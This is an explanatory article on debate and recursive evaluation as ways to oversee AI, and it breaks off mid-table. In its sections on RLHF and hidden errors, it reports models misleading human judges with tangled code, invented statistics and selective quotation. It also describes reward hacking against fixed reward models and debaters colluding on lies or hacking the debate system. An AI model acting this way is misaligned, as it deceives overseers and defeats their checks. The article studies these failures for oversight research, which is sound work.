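# Debate and recursive evaluation as ways to oversee AI, and the assumptions they need to expose hidden errors

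## What problem are debate and recursive evaluation meant to solve?

Debate and recursive evaluation are attempts at scalable oversight, which means accurately supervising an AI on tasks that the supervisor could not do or fully check without help. In a debate, two AIs argue over an answer and a weaker judge, often a person, decides which of them is right. In recursive evaluation, people and AIs keep splitting a task into parts until each part is small enough for someone to judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the problem as how to give an AI accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time.

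Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, first proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks where a person cannot tell whether a result is right, even with an explanation. They distinguished these from tasks that people can perform themselves, which an AI can learn by imitation, and tasks that people cannot perform but where they can recognize a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. Debate and recursive evaluation are still mostly research subjects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

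Suppose an AI agent writes a research review concluding that a certain statistical assumption holds, because a majority of the 99 published papers on the question are sound and support it. The judge could read any one of these papers and decide whether the review describes it correctly, but nobody has time to read all 99. (This example is adapted from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.) If the review counts 66 such papers, the conclusion can be false only if at least 17 of those entries are wrong, but if it counts 50, which is still a majority, a single wrong entry is enough.

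A wrong entry like this is a hidden error, an error that the judge would recognise if someone pointed it out but does not find alone.

### Why approval is not enough

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to do what people want. People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people prefer good work to bad. When they can't tell the two apart, a right answer and a convincing wrong one get the same score, so the training doesn't favour the right one. For example, an AI that read all 99 papers would score no higher than one that skimmed the abstracts and wrote a confident summary.

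Human raters can also favor a wrong answer over a right one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false premise. This happens if such agreement is already over-represented among the outputs that the reward model scores highly. Raters can cause this unintentionally by slightly favoring flattery.

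Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one specific to the task and one built from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot had checked code with about that many simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw a mix of outputs from before and after training.

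| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

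Researchers dispute how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the stories off very early. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough text to settle the question. The reward model never saw the story. They reran the version with the general reward, using a newer base model and giving the full text to both the model being trained and the reward model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original it fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two set-ups, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates some incentive to mislead. *Do Language Models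 Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who say that they withheld the story to imitate hurried people who cannot check a long text, and that many companies truncate inputs too.

The figures in the table therefore hold for these models but are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Scalable oversight is also about an AI with more knowledge than its judge, and neither side's experiments test that case. In the original story experiments, neither the AI nor the reward model usually had enough information to answer the question, and in the corrected rerun both did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case, though with an AI as judge. There, a model training on mathematics against a weaker judge received more and more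 reward while its accuracy fell.

### Three reasons an error stays hidden

The simplest problem is that AI output can be too long for experts to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer could judge any single passage, but having experts read a whole contract to produce one training label is far too expensive. Something similar is already happening in software. Bodkin and colleagues looked at code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Comments are a crude measure of attention, since cleaner code might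 need fewer, but the decline is consistent with their view that the volume of work will overwhelm human oversight well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

A judge may also read the faulty passage and miss the fault because they lack the expertise to recognize it. Suppose the review counts paper 40 as sound, but paper 40 applies a statistical method that is invalid for its data. A judge who doesn't know the method can miss the error even after rereading the paper, and more time helps only if it is enough to learn the subject.

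An AI can also present its work in a way that draws the judge's attention away from errors. Wen and colleagues found that, after training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easy to read and its faults were easy to find. In the story task, the trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised user satisfaction and, with it, several forms of misleading language, including paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. For example, a review could quote a paper's abstract word for word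 and leave out the appendix in which the effect disappears. The AI need not intend to mislead, since training on approval selects for whatever the judge accepts.

The three reasons overlap in practice (tangled code is in effect longer code), but they call for different help. If the work is too long, someone only needs to point the judge to the right page. If the judge lacks expertise, someone needs to explain the point in a way the judge can follow, and such an explanation may not exist. If the AI's presentation is misleading, an opponent can supply what the AI left out, though an opponent who wants to win can mislead the judge in the same ways.

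### The roles, the baseline and the verdict

The judge is the weaker party, a person or a model, whose verdict decides a debate or sets a reward. A debater is an AI rewarded for convincing the judge, and an honest debater argues for what is true. A critic is a debater tasked with finding faults in another AI's answer. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give the example of a critic that reviews code. One AI submits a large change to a program, the critic objects to it, and after some back and forth they disagree only about which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

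To learn whether the opponent helps, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. They assign the expert the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They meant consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF, in which dishonesty is built in rather than merely possible. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that it also resembles everyday chatbot use, where a person is usually reviewing one model's case for one answer.

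Assigning wrong answers keeps a judge from scoring well just by trusting the AI. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol in which the AI picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly choose correctly (one did so over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems), the judge would be very accurate without overseeing anything. The paper also describes consultancy as a weak baseline, since a win for debate may show little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

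A verdict can serve as a training reward, so that the AI gradually learns to give answers that survive scrutiny, or as a check on one output, such as a review that someone must decide whether to rely on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the first use, with debate as a way for a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers. The two uses tolerate different mistakes. A judge who errs at random one time in twenty still gives a usable reward, because training averages over many verdicts, but the AI can learn to exploit mistakes that all lean the same way. When the verdict is a check on a single review, the same error rate means a one-in-twenty chance that the verdict is wrong.

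### What a guarantee would say

Theorists treat debate as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A debater who knows of a flaw in the opponent's case therefore gains by exposing it, provided that the judge can follow the argument. Irving and colleagues base the whole proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in any given setting.

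A proof about such a game has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a correct answer, honestly defended, is accepted whatever the opponent tries. Soundness means that a wrong answer is rejected however its author defends it, provided an honest opponent argues against it. In the review example, completeness prevents a critic from getting a correct count rejected by raising unfounded objections to good papers, and soundness prevents a clever defence from getting a wrong count accepted. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a judge can guarantee soundness by rejecting every review or completeness by accepting every review.

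When people may answer the same question differently each time, the guarantees become probabilistic. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the judge must accept a correct answer with probability at least *c* and a wrong one with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these probabilities. If a single debate gets the right result two times in three, the majority of three independent debates is right 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time, and more repetitions raise this further.

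The proofs also need something to stand in for the human. Theorists use an oracle, a function that anyone in the game can query but nobody can look inside. The judge might ask it, "Is paper 40 sound, and does it support the conclusion?" and get back yes or no. Complexity theory has famous results on how a weak verifier can check the work of a powerful, untrusted prover, but they require an exact description of the computation, and nobody can write down human judgement as a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems fail once the computation can query an oracle, and that setting two provers against each other is a way around this. Each question the judge asks the oracle represents some human time, so a good protocol needs few of them. The debaters can query it too, which represents what a trained model has already learned about how people would answer.

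A limitation of the oracle model is that the oracle's answers define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues object that people make mistakes even when they carry out a check that someone else has prescribed. The model suits errors hidden by length, where the judge would answer correctly about any one paper and the difficulty is choosing which paper to ask about. For errors hidden by missing expertise or by presentation, a proof based on the model applies to a real judge only if that judge answers the final question correctly in the time available.

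## How can a debate let a weak judge settle a question it could not check?

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both AIs are trained to win. After training, a user can take an AI's opening answer and skip the debate, because an AI that has had to defend thousands of answers should have learned to open with one it can defend.

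Each AI chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. In the paper's example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. By now the judge may have changed their mind twice, so how certain the judge feels is a bad guide to when to stop. The debate should end when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

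Two further rules keep the exchange short. First, if Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob only had to show that something beats Alaska. Second, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

### From 99 papers to one

In the review of 99 papers, suppose Alice counts 50 in support, a bare majority. Bob has read all 99 and knows the number is 49. The judge has time to read only one paper. Alice has to split her count between two halves of the list, Bob names the half he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half.

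| Papers in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 50 | 26 in 1–50, 24 in 51–99 | 51–99 |
| 51–99 | 24 | 13 in 51–75, 11 in 76–99 | 51–75 |
| 51–75 | 13 | 6 in 51–63, 7 in 64–75 | 64–75 |
| 64–75 | 7 | 3 in 64–69, 4 in 70–75 | 70–75 |
| 70–75 | 4 | 2 in 70–72, 2 in 73–75 | 70–72 |
| 70–72 | 2 | 1 in 70, 1 in 71–72 | 71–72 |
| 71–72 | 1 | 1 in 71, 0 in 72 | 71 |

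The judge now reads paper 71, finds that it does not support the conclusion, and gives Bob the win. Until then, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up. However Alice splits a total that is too high, at least one half must also be too high, and Bob can keep challenging that half until only one paper is left. If 50 had been correct, Alice could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a paper that she had described correctly.

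Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes among numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits. There are about 10^301 such numbers, far too many to test one by one. But after 1,000 halvings, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge can quickly test whether it is prime.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem generalises this example. A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since *n* bits of memory have 2^n possible states, solving such a problem may take exponentially many steps. Examples include simulating a physical process over a vast stretch of time and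 playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will pick the right answer after a polynomial number of statements if both debaters play perfectly.

Their proof replaces the human with a program *H* that reads a question *q* and returns yes or no. Alone, *H* can settle only problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may supply a solution *x* for *H* to check, the question becomes whether there is an *x* that *H* accepts. Problems of this kind make up the class NP, and a large sudoku is a familiar example. If Bob may then reply with an objection *y*, the question becomes whether Alice has an *x* that *H* accepts whatever *y* Bob chooses. Each extra statement adds another layer:

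∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and marks Alice's choices, while ∀ means "for every" and marks Bob's. By a standard result, every PSPACE problem can be written in this form with a polynomial number of layers. In the debate, Alice and Bob play this formula as a game. If the formula is true, Alice has a good move at every turn, and if it is false, Bob does.

Debate of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible exchange in turn, using only enough memory for one transcript at a time. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain this in *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report on debate.

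Irving and colleagues compare P to training an AI on human demonstrations and NP to training it on human approval of its results. They call these comparisons analogies and don't expect any practical AI to solve all of PSPACE. They argue that, in principle, a judge's weakness need not limit what an AI can learn to answer honestly.

### Why one path is enough

The statements the debaters could make and the possible replies to each form a tree. If a debate had 20 statements, each chosen from only ten options, the tree would contain 10^20 debates, and the judge would see one of them.

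That one debate is evidence about the others only because Bob chose it. He could have attacked any part of Alice's case and had every reason to pick the weakest, so if his best attack fails, the rest of her case is probably sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players. Both inferences fail if one side is much weaker than the other. In Go, the final score would then mostly reflect the difference in skill and be little evidence about the opening move.

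Some arguments seem too long for a debate to settle because each step depends on the one before. Alice can state what she has established by the halfway point, and Bob can choose which half to dispute. Repeating this for ten rounds narrows a dispute over 1,000 steps to a single step.

A judge does not even need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write out every step of the judge's own checking procedure. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three bits of Alice's record (the result of that step and its two inputs). Pointing to one of *m* steps takes log₂ *m* bits, so the judge reads at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is about right if the checking procedure is roughly as long as the input.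 If its length grows as the cube of the input's, the limit is about 63 bits, which is still tiny. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, had already described a voter with time to catch only a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and proved that with the right format the voter can still tell who won.

### Cross-examination

In a debate held in ordinary language, a debater can hide an error by using a term in two senses. Barnes and Christiano's team at OpenAI saw this in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. In one puzzle, a block of ice with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argued about whether the water level changes when the ice melts. The dishonest debater claimed that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase,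 but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but that displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning of "the iceberg" suited the part of the argument under attack, and the character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the switch to the judge.

Their remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which knows nothing of what has happened since, and quote its answers to the judge. A copy that doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack can't choose its definition to defend that half. If copies give different answers to the same question, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. An AI is easy to copy, but with human debaters the team had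 to improvise, for instance by replaying the debate from the point where an answer had changed.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose a short program describes a map with 2^1000 regions, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour it without any two neighbouring regions matching. The full colouring would be too long to write down. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask about one region and then its neighbour, and Alice would pick a second colour that differed from her first. Under cross-examination, Bob puts the two questions to separate copies of Alice, and neither copy knows what the other was asked. To be sure of not contradicting each other, the copies must all answer from one fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists,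 the fixed one must give some pair of neighbouring regions the same colour, and Bob shows that pair to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical cases but had doubts about how it would behave in training. Each debater would have to stay unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though the opponent and the copies are all the same AI. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change). One newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, doesn't use counterarguments, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bringing back both counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

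### Why a human judge needs two debaters

If the judge were a computer program, it could get the right answer from one AI, without a debate. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, even if the verifier does not trust the prover. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

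Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x times y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also have values at other numbers, which have no logical meaning but help expose false claims. For example, at x = 3 and y = 5, "x and y" equals 15. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover gives a false one, checking it at a random number will almost certainly expose it.

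This method fails when the computation depends on human judgement. A person can say whether paper 71 supports the conclusion, but the random check would need an answer about a paper whose number has a 3 and a 5 among its binary digits. No such paper exists, because binary digits can only be 0 or 1.

A relativising proof is one that still works when the computation being checked can consult an arbitrary oracle, which theorists use to represent a person. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note that the debate theorem relativises and IP = PSPACE does not. The debate proof does not depend on how *H* works internally, so *H* can ask a person for an answer and the alternating choices still work as before. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a very simple protocol that uses this property. Alice writes out the whole computation, including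 her prediction of what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgement. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it with at most one question to a person.

In the review, the second debater greatly reduces how much the judge has to read. If a single AI reports 50 supporting papers and one entry is false, a judge who reads 33 papers at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing it. With Bob's help, the judge is certain to find it by reading one paper. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-prover protocol can handle every computation that uses an oracle, for much the same reason. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Some of their own single-prover protocols are for computations whose result holds even if a few answers are wrong.

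### The digit experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random, and used it as the judge. Both debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. In the main version both named their digit in advance, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge then scored higher.

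The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge to evaluate them. For each picture, the liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest debater had to win all nine.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, digits named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
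| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit helped the judge far more than showing two extra pixels. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept the honest debater from showing that the picture was black where an 8 would have had a line.

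The experiment matches the theorem fairly well on a small scale, because its debaters knew their judge perfectly and played close to their best. It is much less relevant to debates in words, where a debater can misstate the evidence as well as select it. Irving and colleagues also tried a game with human players, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could talk freely, but each could reveal only one pixel. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie, because each false detail had to fit the rest of the picture, but they played the game only informally.

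### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes lie in each half of the range, and for numbers of 1,000 binary digits the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10^150 steps. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, point out that the NEXP result needs the same assumption. If the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, they argue, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. MA covers claims that the judge could check in polynomial time, using random numbers, if one AI supplied a written proof. A debater with limited power may also know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many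 steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many, but Li and colleagues note that these solve a more limited class of problems.

The debaters also have to be about equally able, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same network for both, which equalises their knowledge, but one side may still have the easier position. In the digit game with six pixels and fixed claims, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

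The two AIs' interests must be strictly opposed. If both could gain from the same outcome, Bob might accept the false count, and the judge would never hear about paper 71. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs whenever both were honest, but nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the two could agree on consistent-sounding lies. They also worried that an AI might hack the system running the debate so that both sides won every time.

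The result then depends on the judge getting the last step right. A judge who misreads paper 71 accepts a false conclusion about all 99. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to one inference, which the judge can check from its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

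Finally, refuting a lie has to be easier than telling one. When the judge is a program chosen to suit the problem, the theorem guarantees that every false claim has a refutation and that a perfect player will find it. There is no such guarantee with a human judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate in effect assumes one of the AIs is truthful, though other researchers dispute this reading. Even a truthful debater who knows what is wrong must be able to show it to the judge, and in the digit game the ban on revealing black pixels sometimes prevented this.

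## How do recursive methods check a task by checking its parts?

Recursive methods give the parts of a task to AI helpers, and a person combines what the helpers report. In a debate, by contrast, an opponent chooses which part of an argument the judge sees. The main recursive methods use helpers differently. In iterated amplification, they answer subquestions. In recursive reward modelling, they help a person rate another AI's work. In recursive critique, they look for faults in an answer or in another critic's list of faults.

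### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can compare the designs well at a glance, and seeing how one works out takes about ten years. But a person could ask several copies of an AI which design costs less, which serves passengers better and what might go wrong with each, and then weigh the answers. The question about cost splits again into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption.

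A person, *H*, and several copies of an AI, *X*, form a team called Amplify^H(*X*). The team answers a sample of questions while the system records every subquestion and final answer. A second model learns from these records to imitate *H*, who asks useful subquestions and combines the replies. This imitator then works with copies of *X* to answer many more questions than a person would have time for, and *X* learns to give the team's answers by itself.

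At first *X* answers at random, so the team gets right only what the person could have answered alone. *X* learns to copy those easy answers. The person can then use *X*'s answers to work out slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer too, and so on. If every question were split into three, ten levels deep, the full tree would end in 59,049 small questions, but nobody has to work through it. Each round of training splits a question only once, because *X* has already learned to answer the subquestions directly.

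The method works only if a person coordinating several copies of *X* does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues note that *X* would still have something to learn from if ten copies together did only 10% better than one. The method has no outside measure of success, because what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines replies. The trained *X* doesn't keep the splits and may reach its answers in a completely different way, so its answers don't come with parts that anyone could check. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person, helped by the current model, also inspects that model from time to time during training.

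The 2018 experiments used five puzzles with known answers, and a short program took the person's place. In one, *X* had to find where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. For 32 shuffles, the program had *X* find where the item would be after 16, and then where an item starting from there would be after 16 more. *X* learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

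### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a reward model trained on a person's feedback. The person trains a first agent on tasks they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge the work of a second agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person rates the novel using these reports. Each of those jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person has trained the helpers in the same way.

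Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as iterated amplification that trains agents to maximise a reward instead of imitating. An agent that imitates a team will make the team's mistakes about as often as the team does, but one that maximises a reward can learn to exploit those mistakes. In an Atari example that they reproduce, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more reward from that model while its actual game score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct such loopholes as the agent finds them.

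The person must also remember to have every aspect of the work checked. If no helper checks the dialogue, the agent can let it get worse. In the review of 99 papers, helpers could confirm that each entry describes its paper correctly and still miss that two papers report the same study. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could point out what it omits. As the chain gets longer, though, the person does less of the checking and depends more on agents trained in earlier rounds.

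### Critiques of critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Critiques are meant to help because confirming a flaw, such as a bug in a program, takes less work than finding it. However, the models' ability to state flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to recognize flawed answers, so they may have had relevant knowledge that they didn't put into words.

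A critique can also be wrong. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that when a strong model revised its answers using a weaker model's critiques, helpful critiques improved the answers, but misleading ones could make them worse than they would have been without a critique. Someone therefore has to check the critique, and a second critic can help.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, using one critic to check the proofs and a second to check the first critic's work. The first critic, the verifier, lists a proof's faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It was rewarded for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward for the right score while listing faults that didn't exist. The researchers then trained the second critic, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the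 score. Once its ratings formed part of the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds of training, the two checks replaced human labelling, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

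This kind of second check is much better at removing false accusations than at finding missed errors. In the automatic labelling, the meta-verifier examined only reports that claimed to have found a fault. If every report missed the same gap in a proof, the meta-verifier had nothing to examine, and the system labelled the proof correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) also uses a second model to critique the first model's checking of mathematics, and asks it whether the first missed anything. To answer, the second model has to repeat the first one's search of the proof.

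### When is a part easier to judge than the whole?

All three schemes assume that judging a part, or a critique, is easier than judging the whole. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume a version of this, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They support it by analogy with the widely held but unproved belief that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. They note an exception when an AI answers a hard question with only "yes", because the judge can check that answer only by answering the question. Asking for an explanation usually makes checking the easier task again.

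The assumption can also fail because the parts depend on one another. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), was the first large test of splitting a task with human feedback. A program cut novels averaging over 100,000 words into short passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries, until one summary covered the book. At each level, people compared or wrote summaries using only the text being summarised, so they never had to read the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books without splitting them would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

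In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage", but the rest of the chapter makes clear he wanted a dance. A person who checked the summary against that passage alone could easily have approved it. The importance of a detail in a mystery may become clear only at the end, and resentment between two characters may build up through moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues think a better way of splitting the book might solve some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

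### How errors accumulate

Even when each part is easy to judge, checking many parts can make at least one mistake likely. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, and each verdict on a step has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one is wrong in about 63% of cases. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 for each verdict.

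As with repeated debates, taking a majority verdict can reduce errors. If three reviewers checked each step and made mistakes independently, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of a wrong verdict somewhere in the 100 steps to about 3%. The improvement would be far smaller if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. A wrong verdict also does less damage when the conclusion is stable, meaning that a few errors in the parts can't overturn it. In a debate, the risk of error doesn't build up across steps because the judge rules on only one, although a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards a step that the judge is likely to get wrong.

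Errors did build up in the experiments. In the shuffling puzzle, the team's accuracy at each level was slightly lower than *X*'s accuracy one level down, because the team needed several correct answers from *X* to produce one of its own. In the book project, people rated summaries of whole books much lower than any of the separate steps. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human-written summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than people's.

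Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next or whether training can dampen them. If the errors stay within a fixed bound, they say, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, by showing that the first agent is safe and that if any agent is safe, the next one is too.

### Testing recursive critique on people and models

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiques of critiques are easier to judge. Two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. A critic read both answers and gave a verdict, a second-level critic read the answers and two of these critiques, and a third-level critic read two second-level critiques. The researchers recruited 32 graduates and used 64 questions for each test.

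When people did all the work, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66.3% for single answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. Much of that rise came from the extra work. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, and a majority vote among people's answers that took a similar total effort was right 81.8% of the time. Critiques of critiques beat a similar vote among critiques by four points in mathematics, 2.6 points on visual puzzles and about one point or less on the other three tests, with each question worth 1.6 points.

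In the next experiment, people judged the work of two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of these people.

| Test and model | People alone | AI's answers | People shown AI answers | People also shown AI critiques | People also shown AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.75% | 46.09% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
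| Mathematics, larger model | 43.75% | 63.28% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
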